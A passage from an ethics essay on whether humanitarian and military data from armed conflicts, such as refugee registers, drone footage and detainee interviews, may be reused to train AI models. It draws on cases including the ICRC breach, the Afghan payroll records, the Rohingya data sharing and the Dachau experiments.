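- how far those safeguards would protect confidentiality and anonymity

He gives particular weight to people's expectations. He argues that those who give their details for one kind of aid often expect other humanitarian help to follow, and that a very narrow reading of compatibility could therefore deny them that help.

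Suppose an agency holds a register of 40,000 displaced families near a moving front line. Each entry has names, ages, family ties, a location, an iris scan and the interviewer's notes. The agency receives three proposals.

The agency's own analysts want to predict how much food each district will need next spring. This is close to the original purpose, and few families would be surprised by it. Marelli would let an agency use data collected for food and shelter to plan medical services, but would require it to aggregate or anonymise the records before using them to plan next year's budget. A food forecast helps with planning both services and budgets. The simplest answer is to aggregate the records, since the model needs only monthly counts of households by size and district, not names or iris scans.

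The agency should also check whether the register improves the forecast much. Ana Beduschi's *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) describes Project Jetson, which the UN refugee agency used to forecast displacement in Somalia. The forecasts drew on river levels, rainfall, market prices and money sent home by relatives, as well as the agency's own data. If such sources predict food needs nearly as well, using the register at all is hard to justify as necessary. If the register does help, the remaining danger is that a detailed forecast can show an armed group where displaced people will be. Training on aggregated data passes the test, provided that the agency controls who sees the detailed results.

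A software company offers to build a free chatbot that answers displaced people's questions in their own language. In return, it wants the full register and the right to use the trained model in products for other customers. Helping a registered family find a clinic is close to the original purpose, but improving a product for banks and retailers is unrelated, and nobody who registered for food could have expected it. The interviewers' notes are also the most revealing part of the register, because they may record which militia a family fled. Removing names from the notes may not be enough to hide whose story it is, and a language model may memorise parts of them.

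The chatbot doesn't need the register, because the agency's staff can write the opening hours, eligibility rules and sample questions it requires. Under Article 23 of the ICRC's rules, staff may transfer personal data only if the recipient's use stays as close as possible to the ICRC's own purposes and the recipient gets only what it needs. The commercial part of the offer meets neither condition. The agency could accept a chatbot built from public information, but it would have to rely on a contract to prevent other uses of what people type into it. ICRC guidelines (2026) also require the organisation to assess data protection risks before it chooses an outside provider that will handle personal data.

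The company may reply that training is a statistical or scientific use, which both the Handbook and the ICRC's rules can treat as compatible. A model does learn statistical patterns, but the GDPR's preamble describes a statistical use as one that produces aggregate results, which are not used to support decisions about a particular person. The food forecast fits this description, but a chatbot that tells one mother whether she qualifies for cash does not. Whether or not a further use is statistical, Article 3(4) of the ICRC's rules forbids it if its risks to the person outweigh its benefits.

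An army asks for the register to train a model that predicts where civilians will be, and promises to use it to avoid hitting them. It could cite Marelli, who accepts, in principle, further use that is necessary and proportionate to protect public security and the lives of affected people. But he also requires a case-by-case assessment, and rules out uses that may expose people to persecution or prosecution or that breach a duty of confidentiality. The register shows which families have sons of fighting age and which sons are missing. An analyst could use it to look for civilians or for the relatives of enemy soldiers, and the agency could not check which.

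The agency should refuse, because a less intrusive method would provide most of the benefit. Aid agencies already give warring parties the coordinates of camps and hospitals to prevent attacks on them. Some of the notified sites in Syria were still hit, but an army that disregards coordinates is unlikely to pay more attention to a model's predictions.

Article 8(3) of the ICRC's rules allows staff to give data to a party to a conflict after confirming that this is unlikely to create disproportionate risks for the person, the family or the community. The ICRC's 2019 policy on biometric data is stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Red Cross adopts new biometric data policy*, it sets five conditions for sharing with any government, all of which must be met, including the permission of the person concerned. These rules could allow sharing in an individual case, such as when a person wants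 an authority to have proof of identity, but it is very hard to see how a bulk transfer for training could satisfy them.

A humanitarian motive doesn't always make a new use compatible with the original purpose. In another of Marelli's examples, an organisation collects details to help trace a missing person and later wants to use them to ask the authorities to investigate possible violations. He thinks the two purposes may be incompatible, because the request could hurt the people who gave the information and safeguards would be difficult to provide.

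### Why neutrality matters to an aid agency and not to an army

Aid agencies have a reason to refuse military reuse of their data even if the model never identifies anyone. To reach people on both sides of a front line, they need permission from whoever controls the road. Marelli writes that confidentiality may be essential for being accepted by the parties to a conflict, getting close to people in need and keeping staff safe.

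If the agency gives the army its register and the other side finds out or suspects it, that side's commanders may treat registration staff as informants and close the road. Families may stop registering or give false names. The people who then go hungry may never have been in the training data. Anonymising the register does not prevent this, because the damage comes from the agency having helped one side. The Data Responsibility Working Group's definition of sensitive data covers this kind of damage. It includes data whose disclosure is likely to harm a person, or to damage an organisation's ability to work or the public's view of it.

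The army may also get the data indirectly. Haas, a data protection researcher formerly at the ICRC, argued in a 2025 article on the organisation's blog that partnerships with companies such as Palantir, which may also serve non-humanitarian clients, raise the risk that humanitarian data will end up in military or surveillance use. She adds that people may withdraw from an agency just because they see its AI tools as politicised. On this view, an agency should ask who a company's other customers are before choosing it to train even a harmless model.

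Neutrality does not limit how an army reuses its data, because an army is a party to the conflict. It does not need the enemy's permission to operate, and the enemy already assumes that the army's footage will help improve its weapons. The crew that filmed the truck, the soldiers and the woman with the bicycle loses nobody's trust by passing the clip to a developer. Other obligations, such as the duty of constant care, still limit reuse. The nearest equivalent to neutrality is the army's relationship with civilians who report enemy movements through a chatbot. They want to help their own army, so training a detector on their reports is close to what they expected, but they might well object if a company sold the resulting model abroad.

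Purpose limitation is therefore weaker for military data, and an army can weaken it further by defining its purpose broadly. If the purpose of the village clip is "national defence", almost any military model is compatible with it. The test is only useful if the decision-maker describes the purpose as the drone crew would have, for example as finding vehicles on that road. A truck detector fits that purpose closely, but a model that recognises individuals by the way they walk does not, and border control is even less compatible with it.

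One objection to the neutrality argument is that neutrality protects the agency more than the families. A family under shelling may want the army to know where it is. It can tell the army itself or ask the agency to do so, but that doesn't entitle the agency to share the other 39,999 entries. A more practical objection is that warring parties often distrust aid agencies however the agencies handle data. This is true in some places and weakens the argument there, but handing over the register would confirm the suspicion.

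In December 2019, states and Red Cross organisations adopted a non-binding resolution at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent stating that data collected for humanitarian work should serve only that work, as Biometric Update's *Biometrics pose highest challenge to data controls in humanitarian efforts* reports. An agency can cite the resolution when a defence ministry asks for its records. The ICRC has stronger protection, because Article 24 of its rules states that nobody can oblige it to disclose what it learns in its work, and agreements with host states support this. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) discusses one such agreement with Luxembourg. A local charity usually has no such protection, and the police can take its laptops, so it has even more reason not to collect iris scans.

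### What happened to the Red Cross and Afghan records

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had good rules in place when it lost control of a very sensitive dataset. In January 2022, it announced that attackers had broken into servers hosted by a contractor in Switzerland. The servers held data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their relatives, detainees, and people separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had contributed the records. The attackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a security flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched, and went unnoticed for 70 days.

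The documented harm from the breach was to the ICRC's service for tracing missing people. The ICRC had to take the tracing systems offline at a time when the Red Cross and Red Crescent were reuniting about twelve people a day with their families. It did not name the attackers, and said it had no evidence of anyone publishing or trading the records. No public evidence links the breach to an injury or an arrest. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that wanted to find a dissident's relatives would have no reason to reveal its source. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy warns in its guide for aid staff, *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026), that the harm from exposed data can't always be reversed.

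The tracing network already had a code of conduct on data protection, which helped guide the response to the breach, according to a progress report for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024). The breach is relevant to AI training because a developer usually needs a copy of the data, so each training project adds another server that someone has to patch. The breach itself did not involve AI training, and nobody had decided to change the purpose of the data.

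In Afghanistan, the purpose of the data changed because the Taliban took control of the country. When they took Kabul in August 2021, they captured US forces' handheld biometric scanners and the previous government's databases. *MIT Technology Review* reported that month that one database, the payroll system for the Afghan army and police, held about half a million records. Officials had set it up to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who didn't exist. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the recruit's favourite fruit and the names of their father, uncles, grandfathers and the elders who had vouched for them. The system had no policy for deleting data, even in the event of a Taliban takeover.

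An anti-fraud tool had in effect become a list of the new government's former enemies and their relatives, although nobody had changed its entries. Data minimisation would have helped, because a payroll clerk can check that a soldier exists without knowing his uncle's name.

The evidence of harm is stronger than in the Red Cross case, but still incomplete. In 2016, according to local reports, Taliban fighters stopped buses in Kunduz province, used a biometric scanner to pick out members of the security forces, and killed some of them. In March 2022, Human Rights Watch reported that a former commander said the Taliban had scanned his irises and taken his fingerprints while holding him in Kandahar. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023. Its count doesn't show how the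 killers found their victims, and in a village they often would not have needed a database. The records probably made some of these people easier to find, but nobody has shown how many.

Both cases show that the party who ends up with the data may be quite different from the one who first received it, as also happened when data on Rohingya refugees reached the government of Myanmar. When an agency weighs the consequences of a new use, it should therefore consider who could hold the data or the model in five years, as well as the developer who is asking now. The cases do not show how often an approved transfer for training leads to harm.

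### Gaps in the guidance

In *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review in BMC Medical Ethics, Kreutzer, Orbinski and colleagues conclude that humanitarian guidance does not adequately address the risks of AI. They searched 20 databases for peer-reviewed work published since 2010 in English, French or Spanish, in two rounds that ended in September 2024. Two reviewers screened 16,200 records by title, abstract and then full text, which left 218 studies. The team coded the concerns in each study and grouped them into 22 ethical issues under four headings from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

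Only 40 studies raised concerns about using data beyond its original purpose. The most common concern, raised in 134 studies, was privacy when personal data reaches third parties. Dependence on a political, economic or military body came up in 107, and data processing that benefits or appears to benefit one side of a conflict came up in 67. Among the 66 studies that discussed AI, 48 mentioned biased processing that could make aid distribution unfair, and 41 mentioned privacy.

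These figures count how often scholars raise a problem, not how often it occurs. About half of the studies (113) cited a real example, usually from news reports or other publications. Only seven had an author from a humanitarian organisation and only four an author from a low-income country, so the people who run the registers and the people listed in them are nearly absent from the authorship. Purpose limitation may rank low only because academics are more used to writing about privacy.

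Kreutzer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing guidance is comprehensive enough to deal with all 22 of their issues in practice. This conclusion also rests on less evidence than their counts do, because they left out non-academic publications, where most humanitarian guidance appears, and did not score the guidelines against the issues one by one. The Handbook's current edition came out a month after their last search. Their criticism is still plausible for training in particular, because the six factors cover what an agency should consider but not how to weigh a small risk to each of 40,000 families against a modest improvement in a forecast.

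### The cost of refusing

Strict limits on reusing data also harm people, though this harm is easy to overlook because nobody reports the help that an unbuilt tool would have provided. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that by the end of 2024 donors had given $21.2 billion of the $49.6 billion needed that year, enough to help 198 million of the 323 million people in need. If an agency's data would improve a forecast enough to get food to a district a month earlier, withholding the data leaves some people hungry.

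Refusing to allow training on aid agencies' records can also make the available tools worse. Haas notes that most aid organisations rely on models from a few large companies, trained on data that often leaves out remote and linguistically diverse communities. If agencies never let their own records be used, the models they buy will keep serving those communities badly. She asks whether a tool's risks are acceptable compared with the alternatives. Her example is Meditron, a medical language model that the ICRC was considering in 2025, which would make mistakes but might still help a nurse who has no specialist to call.

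This argument is strong for tools that the agency controls and that serve the people in the data, and Marelli's test already allows them. It gives little support to the commercial chatbot and even less to the army's model, whose benefits to the registered families are uncertain and whose risks fall largely on them. Haas also observes that people who distrust a system participate less, which leaves the agency with less data it can ethically collect. An agency that shares its register too freely may therefore end up with a worse forecast.

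More data doesn't always bring more help. Beduschi cites studies of the Ebola outbreaks in West Africa that found analysing big data was not always as effective as investing in public health and social infrastructure. Before an agency relaxes a limit on reusing data, it should ask whether the model would change what the agency does, since a precise forecast of hunger is of little use to an organisation that can't afford food to distribute.

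A temporary halt is another option. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, Oxfam paused its use of biometrics in 2015 to study the risks and adopted a policy on their ethical use in 2021. Six years is a long time in an emergency, and they cite no estimate of how much the pause harmed or protected the people Oxfam serves.

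## Consent and what can stand in for it

People's consent can sometimes justify a use of their data that fails the purpose test. None of the 40,000 displaced families expected a software company to get the register, but a mother who knew what the company wanted and was happy to help could agree to share her own entry. War makes such consent rare. The woman on the village road doesn't know that a drone filmed her, and a refugee at a registration desk will agree to almost anything to get food.

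### Four conditions

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, and it requires withdrawal to be as easy as giving consent. For training, this comes to four conditions:

- Information. Somebody tells the person who will train the model, with which data and for what purpose, and who might get the model afterwards.
- Understanding. The person grasps what this could mean for them and their family.
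- Freedom to refuse. The person can say no without losing anything they would otherwise have had.
- Ability to withdraw. The person can change their mind later, and doing so has some effect.

Informed consent can't require knowing how training works, or hardly anyone could give it. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing much anatomy. But the person does need to know that traces of their data may stay in the model, that strangers (possibly including an army) may use the model, and that nobody can easily remove their contribution.

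| Person | Information | Understanding | Freedom to refuse | Ability to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee registering for food | Possible, in the right language | Doubtful in a hurried interview | Only if food doesn't depend on the answer | Easy for the register, hard for a trained model |
| Civilian filmed from the air | None | None | None | None, since she doesn't know the clip exists |
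| Prisoner | Possible | Possible | None while the captor controls daily life | On paper only |
| Child | Usually goes to an adult | Depends on age | Depends on the adult | Matters most once the child has grown up |
| Enemy soldier in the field | None | None | None | None |
| State's own drone pilot | Easy | Better than anyone else's | Limited by orders | Limited, especially after the army shares the footage |

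People who use a road near the front don't thereby consent to being filmed, even if they all know about the drones. The woman with the bicycle has to get home, and knowing that a camera may be overhead is very different from agreeing to help train a weapon. Asking her afterwards would not easily fix this, because the army would first have to identify her, which would intrude on her more than the training does.

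### What happened to the Rohingya refugees' data

Consent seems much easier to get from a refugee at a registration desk, because someone is there to ask for it. In 2018, UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees, most of whom had fled a military crackdown in Myanmar the year before. Bangladesh wanted to issue an identity card, the Smart Card, which refugees needed for food, health care and other services. It also wanted details that it could send to Myanmar, which would decide who was eligible to return. Officers collected names, family ties, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans for both purposes in one interview.

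Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, and on conversations with 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers. Twenty-three of the refugees said that when they registered, they thought the exercise was only a headcount and a way to get the Smart Card. Three of them heard afterwards that it might be connected to repatriation. One man saw from his receipt, once he was back at his tent, that an officer had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

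UNHCR's public messages had made things worse. In September 2018, one of its registration officers told listeners of a Rohingya radio show that the card was not connected to repatriation, though he mentioned that Bangladesh would share some limited information with Myanmar. That November, after refugees protested in the camps, another official told Reuters that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that Reuters had left out the context.

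Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. UNHCR said it had no role in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 they included data from the joint registration, such as images of thumbprints. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people. They included 21 of the refugees interviewed, who all hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them to return. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back by the time of the report, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm.

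Refugees in Bangladesh told Human Rights Watch that they had signed nothing. UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) contradicts their account on almost every point. According to UNHCR, staff asked every family separately and expressly about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled them in their own languages, and confirmed their consent at least twice before taking a signature. UNHCR also says that families who refused got the same aid.

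The interviews can't show how often consent failed. The 24 people interviewed were clearly not a random sample, since 21 were on a list that included only about 5 percent of the people whose names Bangladesh had submitted. But UNHCR claims that its staff asked everyone for consent, and a few credible exceptions are enough to refute that. An independent audit of the signed forms could resolve much of the disagreement.

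Part of the case against UNHCR rests on its own account. Its staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. The agency also admitted that it had not carried out a full data protection impact assessment, which its own policy requires, and that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases. So even if an officer asked every family for consent, the families agreed without being told the dangers. An honest explanation would have begun with the fact that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and again in the 1990s.

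Myanmar is still checking the 828,824 people on the list. By the end of July 2026 it had checked 426,545 and labelled 4,241 of them as involved in terrorist activities, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). One of the refugees interviewed five years earlier had feared this kind of accusation. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* explains that Bangladesh has since assured the agency it will not share data with third parties, including Myanmar. The assurances came too late for the 829,036 people whose data had already been sent, a figure Bangladesh's foreign minister gave parliament, according to BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*.

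UNHCR no longer relies on consent for registration. Its *Privacy Notice* for the camps instead cites its mandate to protect refugees, and warns that objecting may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the loss of aid. This is harsh, but more open than a tick box that people believed they had to accept. For sharing data with Myanmar, the notice still requires the refugee to have made an informed decision to return.

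This case involved no AI model. Consent still went wrong, even though sending a list to a named government is much simpler to explain than training a model. An agency that wants permission to train should therefore issue the card first and ask about training weeks later, through someone who has no say over rations. Human Rights Watch similarly recommends separating registration for services from data collection for repatriation.

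### Prisoners, children and a state's own pilots

A prisoner of war who understands a consent form may still not be free to refuse it, because the army presenting it also decides what he eats, when he can write home and perhaps when he leaves. Article 7 of the Third Geneva Convention bars prisoners of war from renouncing their rights under the Convention, so a signature can't waive the protection against public curiosity in Article 13. Additional Protocol I also forbids some medical procedures, such as experiments, even with the prisoner's consent.

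The Convention is much less clear about data. Lubin notes in *Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* that none of the main treaties on the conduct of war explicitly mentions privacy or data protection, and he leaves open what rights prisoners have over their devices and cloud files. An army shouldn't treat a prisoner's agreement as permission to train, even if it argues that he may sign away whatever the Convention doesn't protect, because he is under the same pressure whichever right is at stake. A former prisoner who has gone home is in a better position to consent. He could offer his own surrender video to a project that teaches models to recognise surrender, provided his own government isn't pressing him to.

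An adult usually consents on a child's behalf, and that consent may be no better than the adult's consent to the use of their own data. In *Not child's play*, Radu and Olliaro (2023) write that people who need aid may agree to the use of their data without understanding the possible consequences or without a real choice, and that children might never be asked. Their example is records of child-headed households, which would show an abuser where unsupervised children live. These households also have no parent to consent for the children.

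A parent can reasonably agree to a use that helps their own child, such as tracing a missing brother. It's much less clear that a parent is entitled to donate images of their child's face to a general recognition model, since the child gains almost nothing from it and lives with the consequences longest. If the child is old enough to object, the objection should count even when the parent agrees.

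The state's own drone pilot is the best informed of the people whose data the clip contains. He never appears in it, but the footage records where he flew, what he noticed and how he handled the drone. An army can order him to record and upload it, and should call this an order and justify it as one, since an officer who asks a subordinate for "consent" will nearly always get it. His consent matters for uses that go beyond his service, such as a company selling software that imitates his flying. He could give it after he leaves the army, or to someone outside his chain of command. His consent covers only him, so a pilot who donates his footage can't give permission for the soldiers and the woman on the road.

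### Whether an enemy soldier loses his claim over the footage

Using the clip may still require a justification to the enemy soldiers in it. If a soldier beside a truck has lost his right not to be killed, he would seem to have also lost the much smaller right not to have his image used to train a detector, but this may not follow.

This argument treats liability as a general loss of status, so that a person liable to something terrible is also liable to anything milder. Philosophers of self-defence mostly use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense*, an attacker lacks a right not to be killed "in the circumstances". A man who breaks into a house with a gun may be liable to a violent defence, but that doesn't give the householder a right to his medical records.

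The philosopher McMahan argues in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011) that liability depends on what a person does, not on membership of a group. He considers how much wrongful harm will occur unless someone harms the person, how much the person contributes to it, whether they could foresee it, what excuses they have, whether others are more responsible, and how far harming them would reduce the threat. On his account, a person isn't liable to be killed if killing them would achieve nothing, even if they culpably supported the war. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan's basic case is that harm must fall on somebody, and it falls on the person responsible instead of an innocent person.

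Training on the clip does very little to stop the soldier in it. By the time the detector is ready, he may be dead, captured or back home. An army can answer that his force is still attacking, and that a better detector reduces the overall threat he contributes to. That is a decent argument for retraining a detector every few weeks in the same war. It gets weaker as the war winds down, and it fails when a company sells the model to another army for use against people he has no connection to.

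Both sides in a war will also argue that enemy soldiers have forfeited the relevant rights. McMahan thinks that soldiers who fight for a just cause keep their right not to be killed, so on his account only one side could normally use this argument. Michael Walzer treats soldiers on both sides as moral equals, which would let each army train on the other's men. But *Limiting the Killing in War* points out that both philosophers assume the rules of war rest on which rights individuals keep and which they forfeit. Neither philosopher thinks a soldier forfeits every right.

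Forfeiting a right is also different from waiving one, because a waiver is a choice and a conscript may never have made any choice. Even a volunteer, who accepted that the enemy might shoot at him, didn't agree that his face could circulate among annotators, that his mother could find the clip online, or that his commanders could learn he had raised his hands. His interest in preventing these things survives his loss of protection from attack, and most of it survives his death, at least for his family.

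The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* discusses a victim who could escape a murderer by parachute but shoots him instead. Most people agree that this unnecessary harm is wrong, but theorists dispute whether it wrongs the murderer. A developer doesn't have to settle that dispute. A truck detector can learn without anyone's face, so keeping the faces is wrong whether or not it wrongs the men pictured.

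A soldier who surrenders is no longer liable to attack, so the argument from liability does not justify using footage of his surrender, even though that footage is the most useful for training a model to spare people like him. The better argument is that using it may save lives. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person harmed on these grounds keeps his right not to be harmed, and many people think he is owed compensation. Here that would mean at least hiding his identity and keeping the clip from his commanders. His legal protection is less certain. Sari and Tinkler, in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, note that the treaties set no explicit limit on incidental harm to enemy personnel who are no longer liable to attack, but they find it difficult to reconcile unlimited exposure to such harm with the humanitarian purpose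 of the law.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

When a refugee withdraws consent, an agency can delete her record from its register. Her data can't be deleted from a trained model in the same way, because it and thousands of other examples have all shifted the model's internal numbers. The developer can retrain the model without her data, try to remove her influence, which technical safeguards allow only in part, or stop using the model. Developers are unlikely to do any of these at the request of one displaced person.

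The GDPR doesn't clearly require a company to change a trained model when someone withdraws consent. Under Article 7(3), withdrawal doesn't affect the lawfulness of earlier processing, so a company may argue that it has no effect on a finished training run. Whether the model still contains personal data depends partly on what it has memorised.

Ethically, a person who consents must be able to limit what happens next. A right to withdraw that ends on a known date can be enough for valid consent, just as someone interviewed for a book can pull out until it goes to print. The developer should name the date and wait some weeks between the consent and the training. If someone withdraws after that date, the developer should still remove their data from the dataset so that the next version of the model is not trained on it. This can be practical for systems that developers retrain every few weeks,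 but the old versions must also go out of use.

Withdrawal also conflicts with anonymity. To remove a person's examples, the developer has to know which ones are theirs, but deleting names and coordinates is one of the main ways to protect participants. A numbered receipt that only the participant holds would help, although it might be dangerous to carry through a checkpoint.

Biometric data is the hardest case, because people can't replace it. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman warned in 2017 that the Rohingya registration might lead refugees to believe that aid depended on giving their data, and that biometric data is "virtually impossible to get rid of" after sharing. Children have a particular claim to have their data removed. The GDPR's preamble mentions people who consented as children without being fully aware of the risks, and Radu and Olliaro want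 humanitarian AI systems to be able to unlearn data in situations of high vulnerability. Until a developer can show that unlearning works, children's identifiable data should stay out of any model that the developer couldn't discard.

### Justifications that don't need consent

Most people in conflict data never consent to its use, so developers and agencies look for a substitute. The oldest is vital interests, which means that using the data is necessary to protect someone's life or safety. It allows a doctor to treat an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, or an agency to search for a missing child. It usually doesn't justify training a model, because a developer who has six months to build one generally has time to ask for consent, and the model seldom saves the people whose data went into it. *Legal bases for Data processing*, a guide from CartONG, a French charity that supports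 aid groups with data, adds that organisations can't rely on vital interests for health data or other special categories if the person is capable of consenting. Under the GDPR, those categories include iris scans that identify people.

Public interest is more promising. An agency can't get considered consent from every household before it feeds a camp. Relying on its legal mandate also makes the agency responsible for the decision, whereas a consent form shifts part of that responsibility onto a hungry person. For these reasons, UNHCR's present approach to registration is defensible. The weakness is that the institution decides for itself what is necessary, and it soon starts to treat what is convenient as necessary. A mandate to protect refugees doesn't include improving a supplier's product. A defence ministry has a similar problem when the people in its footage aren't part of the public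 it claims to act for. The woman on the road belongs to the public that a Ukrainian ministry serves, but not to the one that a Russian ministry serves.

Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to if someone had been able to explain the use to them. It is the only substitute that starts from the woman's own point of view. She would quite possibly want an army's drones to be better at telling her from a soldier, and she would probably not want a model that recognises people by the way they walk. The objection is that people aren't bound by an agreement they never made, and that a developer who guesses her answer will tend to guess one that suits the developer. An independent researcher could reduce the guesswork by describing the proposed model to a few hundred residents of similar villages and publishing what they accept and refuse. The results would be evidence of whether she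 would have consented, though not consent itself.

Some harms fall on whole groups. A forecast that shows where a displaced community is sheltering endangers everyone in it, including those who refused to take part. This is the best reason to ask a community as well as its members. Representatives can also bargain over terms in a way that one family can't, but they may owe their position to someone else. A camp representative appointed by the Bangladeshi government told one of the Rohingya refugees that he was on a list. Community consent is therefore more useful as a veto than as a permission. In 2018 many refugees protested against the registration, but it went ahead, and camp authorities met some of the protests with violence.

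A government may also claim to consent for its citizens, as Ukraine in effect does when it lets foreign companies train on footage of Ukrainian villages. A state under invasion can conscript people and requisition their trucks, so it can presumably license video of a road. This is a good argument for legal authority, but calling it consent is misleading, because the citizens haven't agreed to anything and secrecy keeps most of them from objecting. The argument also doesn't cover enemy soldiers or foreigners, and it is indefensible when the state persecutes the people it claims to speak for, as Myanmar does the Rohingya. A government that relies on its authority should pass and publish a rule in which it lists the permitted uses and states whether they include export.

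Opt-out takes little effort to run and respects the people who object most strongly, so it suits cases where a developer can reach everyone, such as a brigade's pilots or the users of an aid agency's chatbot. Silence is very weak evidence of consent if people haven't heard of the training or are afraid to speak up. To opt out, the woman on the road would have to tell an army which figure in the video was her. A family can't freely opt out if it would lose its rations by doing so.

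Benefit-sharing gives something back to the people whose data made the model useful. For example, a company that profits from footage of a district could adapt its detector to find mines in the district's fields. This doesn't require identifying anyone in the footage, and it provides part of the compensation still owed when training is justified as the lesser evil. But it doesn't amount to permission, and offering money to destitute people in advance can become another kind of pressure. A developer should first justify the training on other grounds and then share the benefits.

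### Where consent can decide

Consent can be enough to justify using an adult's data if that person can refuse safely. A pilot can consent to a company using his flying data for a commercial product, and a refugee can consent to an optional use if the request is kept separate from aid. A resident who offers her own video can consent to the use of her own image and voice, but using footage of the neighbours, wounded strangers and dead people in it needs a separate justification. The families of the dead may have a say in how that footage is used.

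A prisoner's or child's refusal should be decisive, but their agreement should not be enough on its own. People under pressure tend to say yes, so agreement is weak evidence of what they want, while a refusal made despite the pressure is almost certainly sincere.

Consent can't be the basis for using footage of civilians filmed from the air, data on enemy soldiers, or registers that an agency collected in exchange for aid. The developer needs a public-interest justification with legal authority behind it, and has to show that training requires these particular records, that removing faces and places would defeat the model's purpose, and that people like those in the data stand to benefit. Someone other than the developer should check these claims. A model trained on the village clip to avoid targeting cyclists and surrendering soldiers could pass. A truck detector could also pass, but only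 if the woman's face and the coordinates of her house were removed from the data.

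## Data obtained unlawfully or by force

An official can trace every step in the village clip's history, because a drone crew filmed it and uploaded it to its own army's servers. Other datasets pass through several hands before reaching a developer, and along the way an interrogator may have beaten a prisoner, an agency may have tapped phones without authority, or soldiers may have taken a server. The decision-maker has to find out which of these happened, often from very poor records, and then decide whether it rules out training on the data.

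### Tracing a dataset to its source

Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, explains why documentation of battlefield evidence is poor. Soldiers may have only five to ten minutes at a site, possibly under fire, so they often leave out photographs, the exact location and even the collector's name. The chain of custody may have gaps, and detainees' statements may not have been voluntary. A state also ordinarily does not pass on material from an ally without the ally's permission.

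Wells is concerned with criminal trials, where a judge can exclude one doubtful exhibit. After a developer has trained on a doubtful batch, nobody can easily remove its influence from the model, so the check has to come first. It should cover each batch separately and answer five questions:

- Who collected the records, where and when?
- Which order, law or warrant authorised the collection?
- Were the people in the records in custody, and who was holding them?
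- Who has had the data since, and did each holder have the right to pass it on?
- What did each holder change, including labels, translations and deletions?

Buyers should not rely solely on a seller's account of how data was obtained. Suppose a contractor offers a ministry 10,000 recorded interviews to train a speech recogniser, and the file dates and interviewers' names show that most of them took place in one detention centre. The ministry can compare the dates with reports about the centre from UN monitors, former detainees and journalists. If these sources documented torture there in those months, the ministry should treat every recording from the centre as coerced unless the contractor can show otherwise.

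If a batch of truck videos has no log, the cause is probably carelessness, but a missing log for detainee interviews should count heavily against the seller. Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, describes a useful precedent. In 1986 a researcher presented work on schizophrenia that used a German collection of brains, two of them from twin brothers who may have died of deliberate starvation and neglect in a Nazi-era hospital. Two doctors at the US National Institute of Mental Health advised him to leave out both brains until someone had investigated. They also urged curators to check every specimen from the Nazi years, and Cohen adds that without such a review the suspicious brains would cast doubt on the whole collection. A developer can likewise set doubtful batches aside and train on the rest.

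### The Dachau hypothermia experiments

A long-running argument over data from an atrocity concerns experiments at the Dachau concentration camp in 1942 and 1943. Doctors put prisoners in tanks of ice water because the German air force wanted to know how long airmen shot down over the North Sea could survive and how best to rewarm them. According to the Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library, the doctors experimented on about 280 to 300 victims, some of them two or three times. Between 80 and 90 died.

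Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor, analysed the captured reports after the war, and other scientists began to cite them. The ethicist Gillam notes that papers from the 1950s to the 1980s cited the reports without indicating what kind of data they contained.

The argument for using the results is that they could save lives and cannot be obtained ethically. Robert Pozos, an American physiologist, would not let his volunteers' temperature fall below 36°C, so he had no measurements from the dangerous range. John Hayward, a Canadian biologist, used the Dachau cooling curve to estimate how long survival suits would protect people in near-fatal cold. Cohen quotes him as saying that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". Cohen compares the data to a heart that a surgeon has murdered one patient to obtain for another. Throwing the heart away would not bring the dead man back,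 and the second patient would die. Cohen concedes that the data is less certain than the heart to save a life.

Robert Berger, a heart surgeon and Holocaust survivor, disputed the quality of the data. His review, *Nazi Science* (1990), found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility". Kacper Niburski's *Ice Cold* (2014) summarises these as inconsistencies, falsification and signs of fabrication. Cohen describes a large discrepancy that Alexander had noticed before Berger. Sigmund Rascher, one of the experimenters, told Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that the victims took 53 to 100 minutes to die, but his own laboratory notes gave 80 minutes to five or six hours. A rescue service that relied on Rascher's report to Himmler might call off a search while people were still alive.

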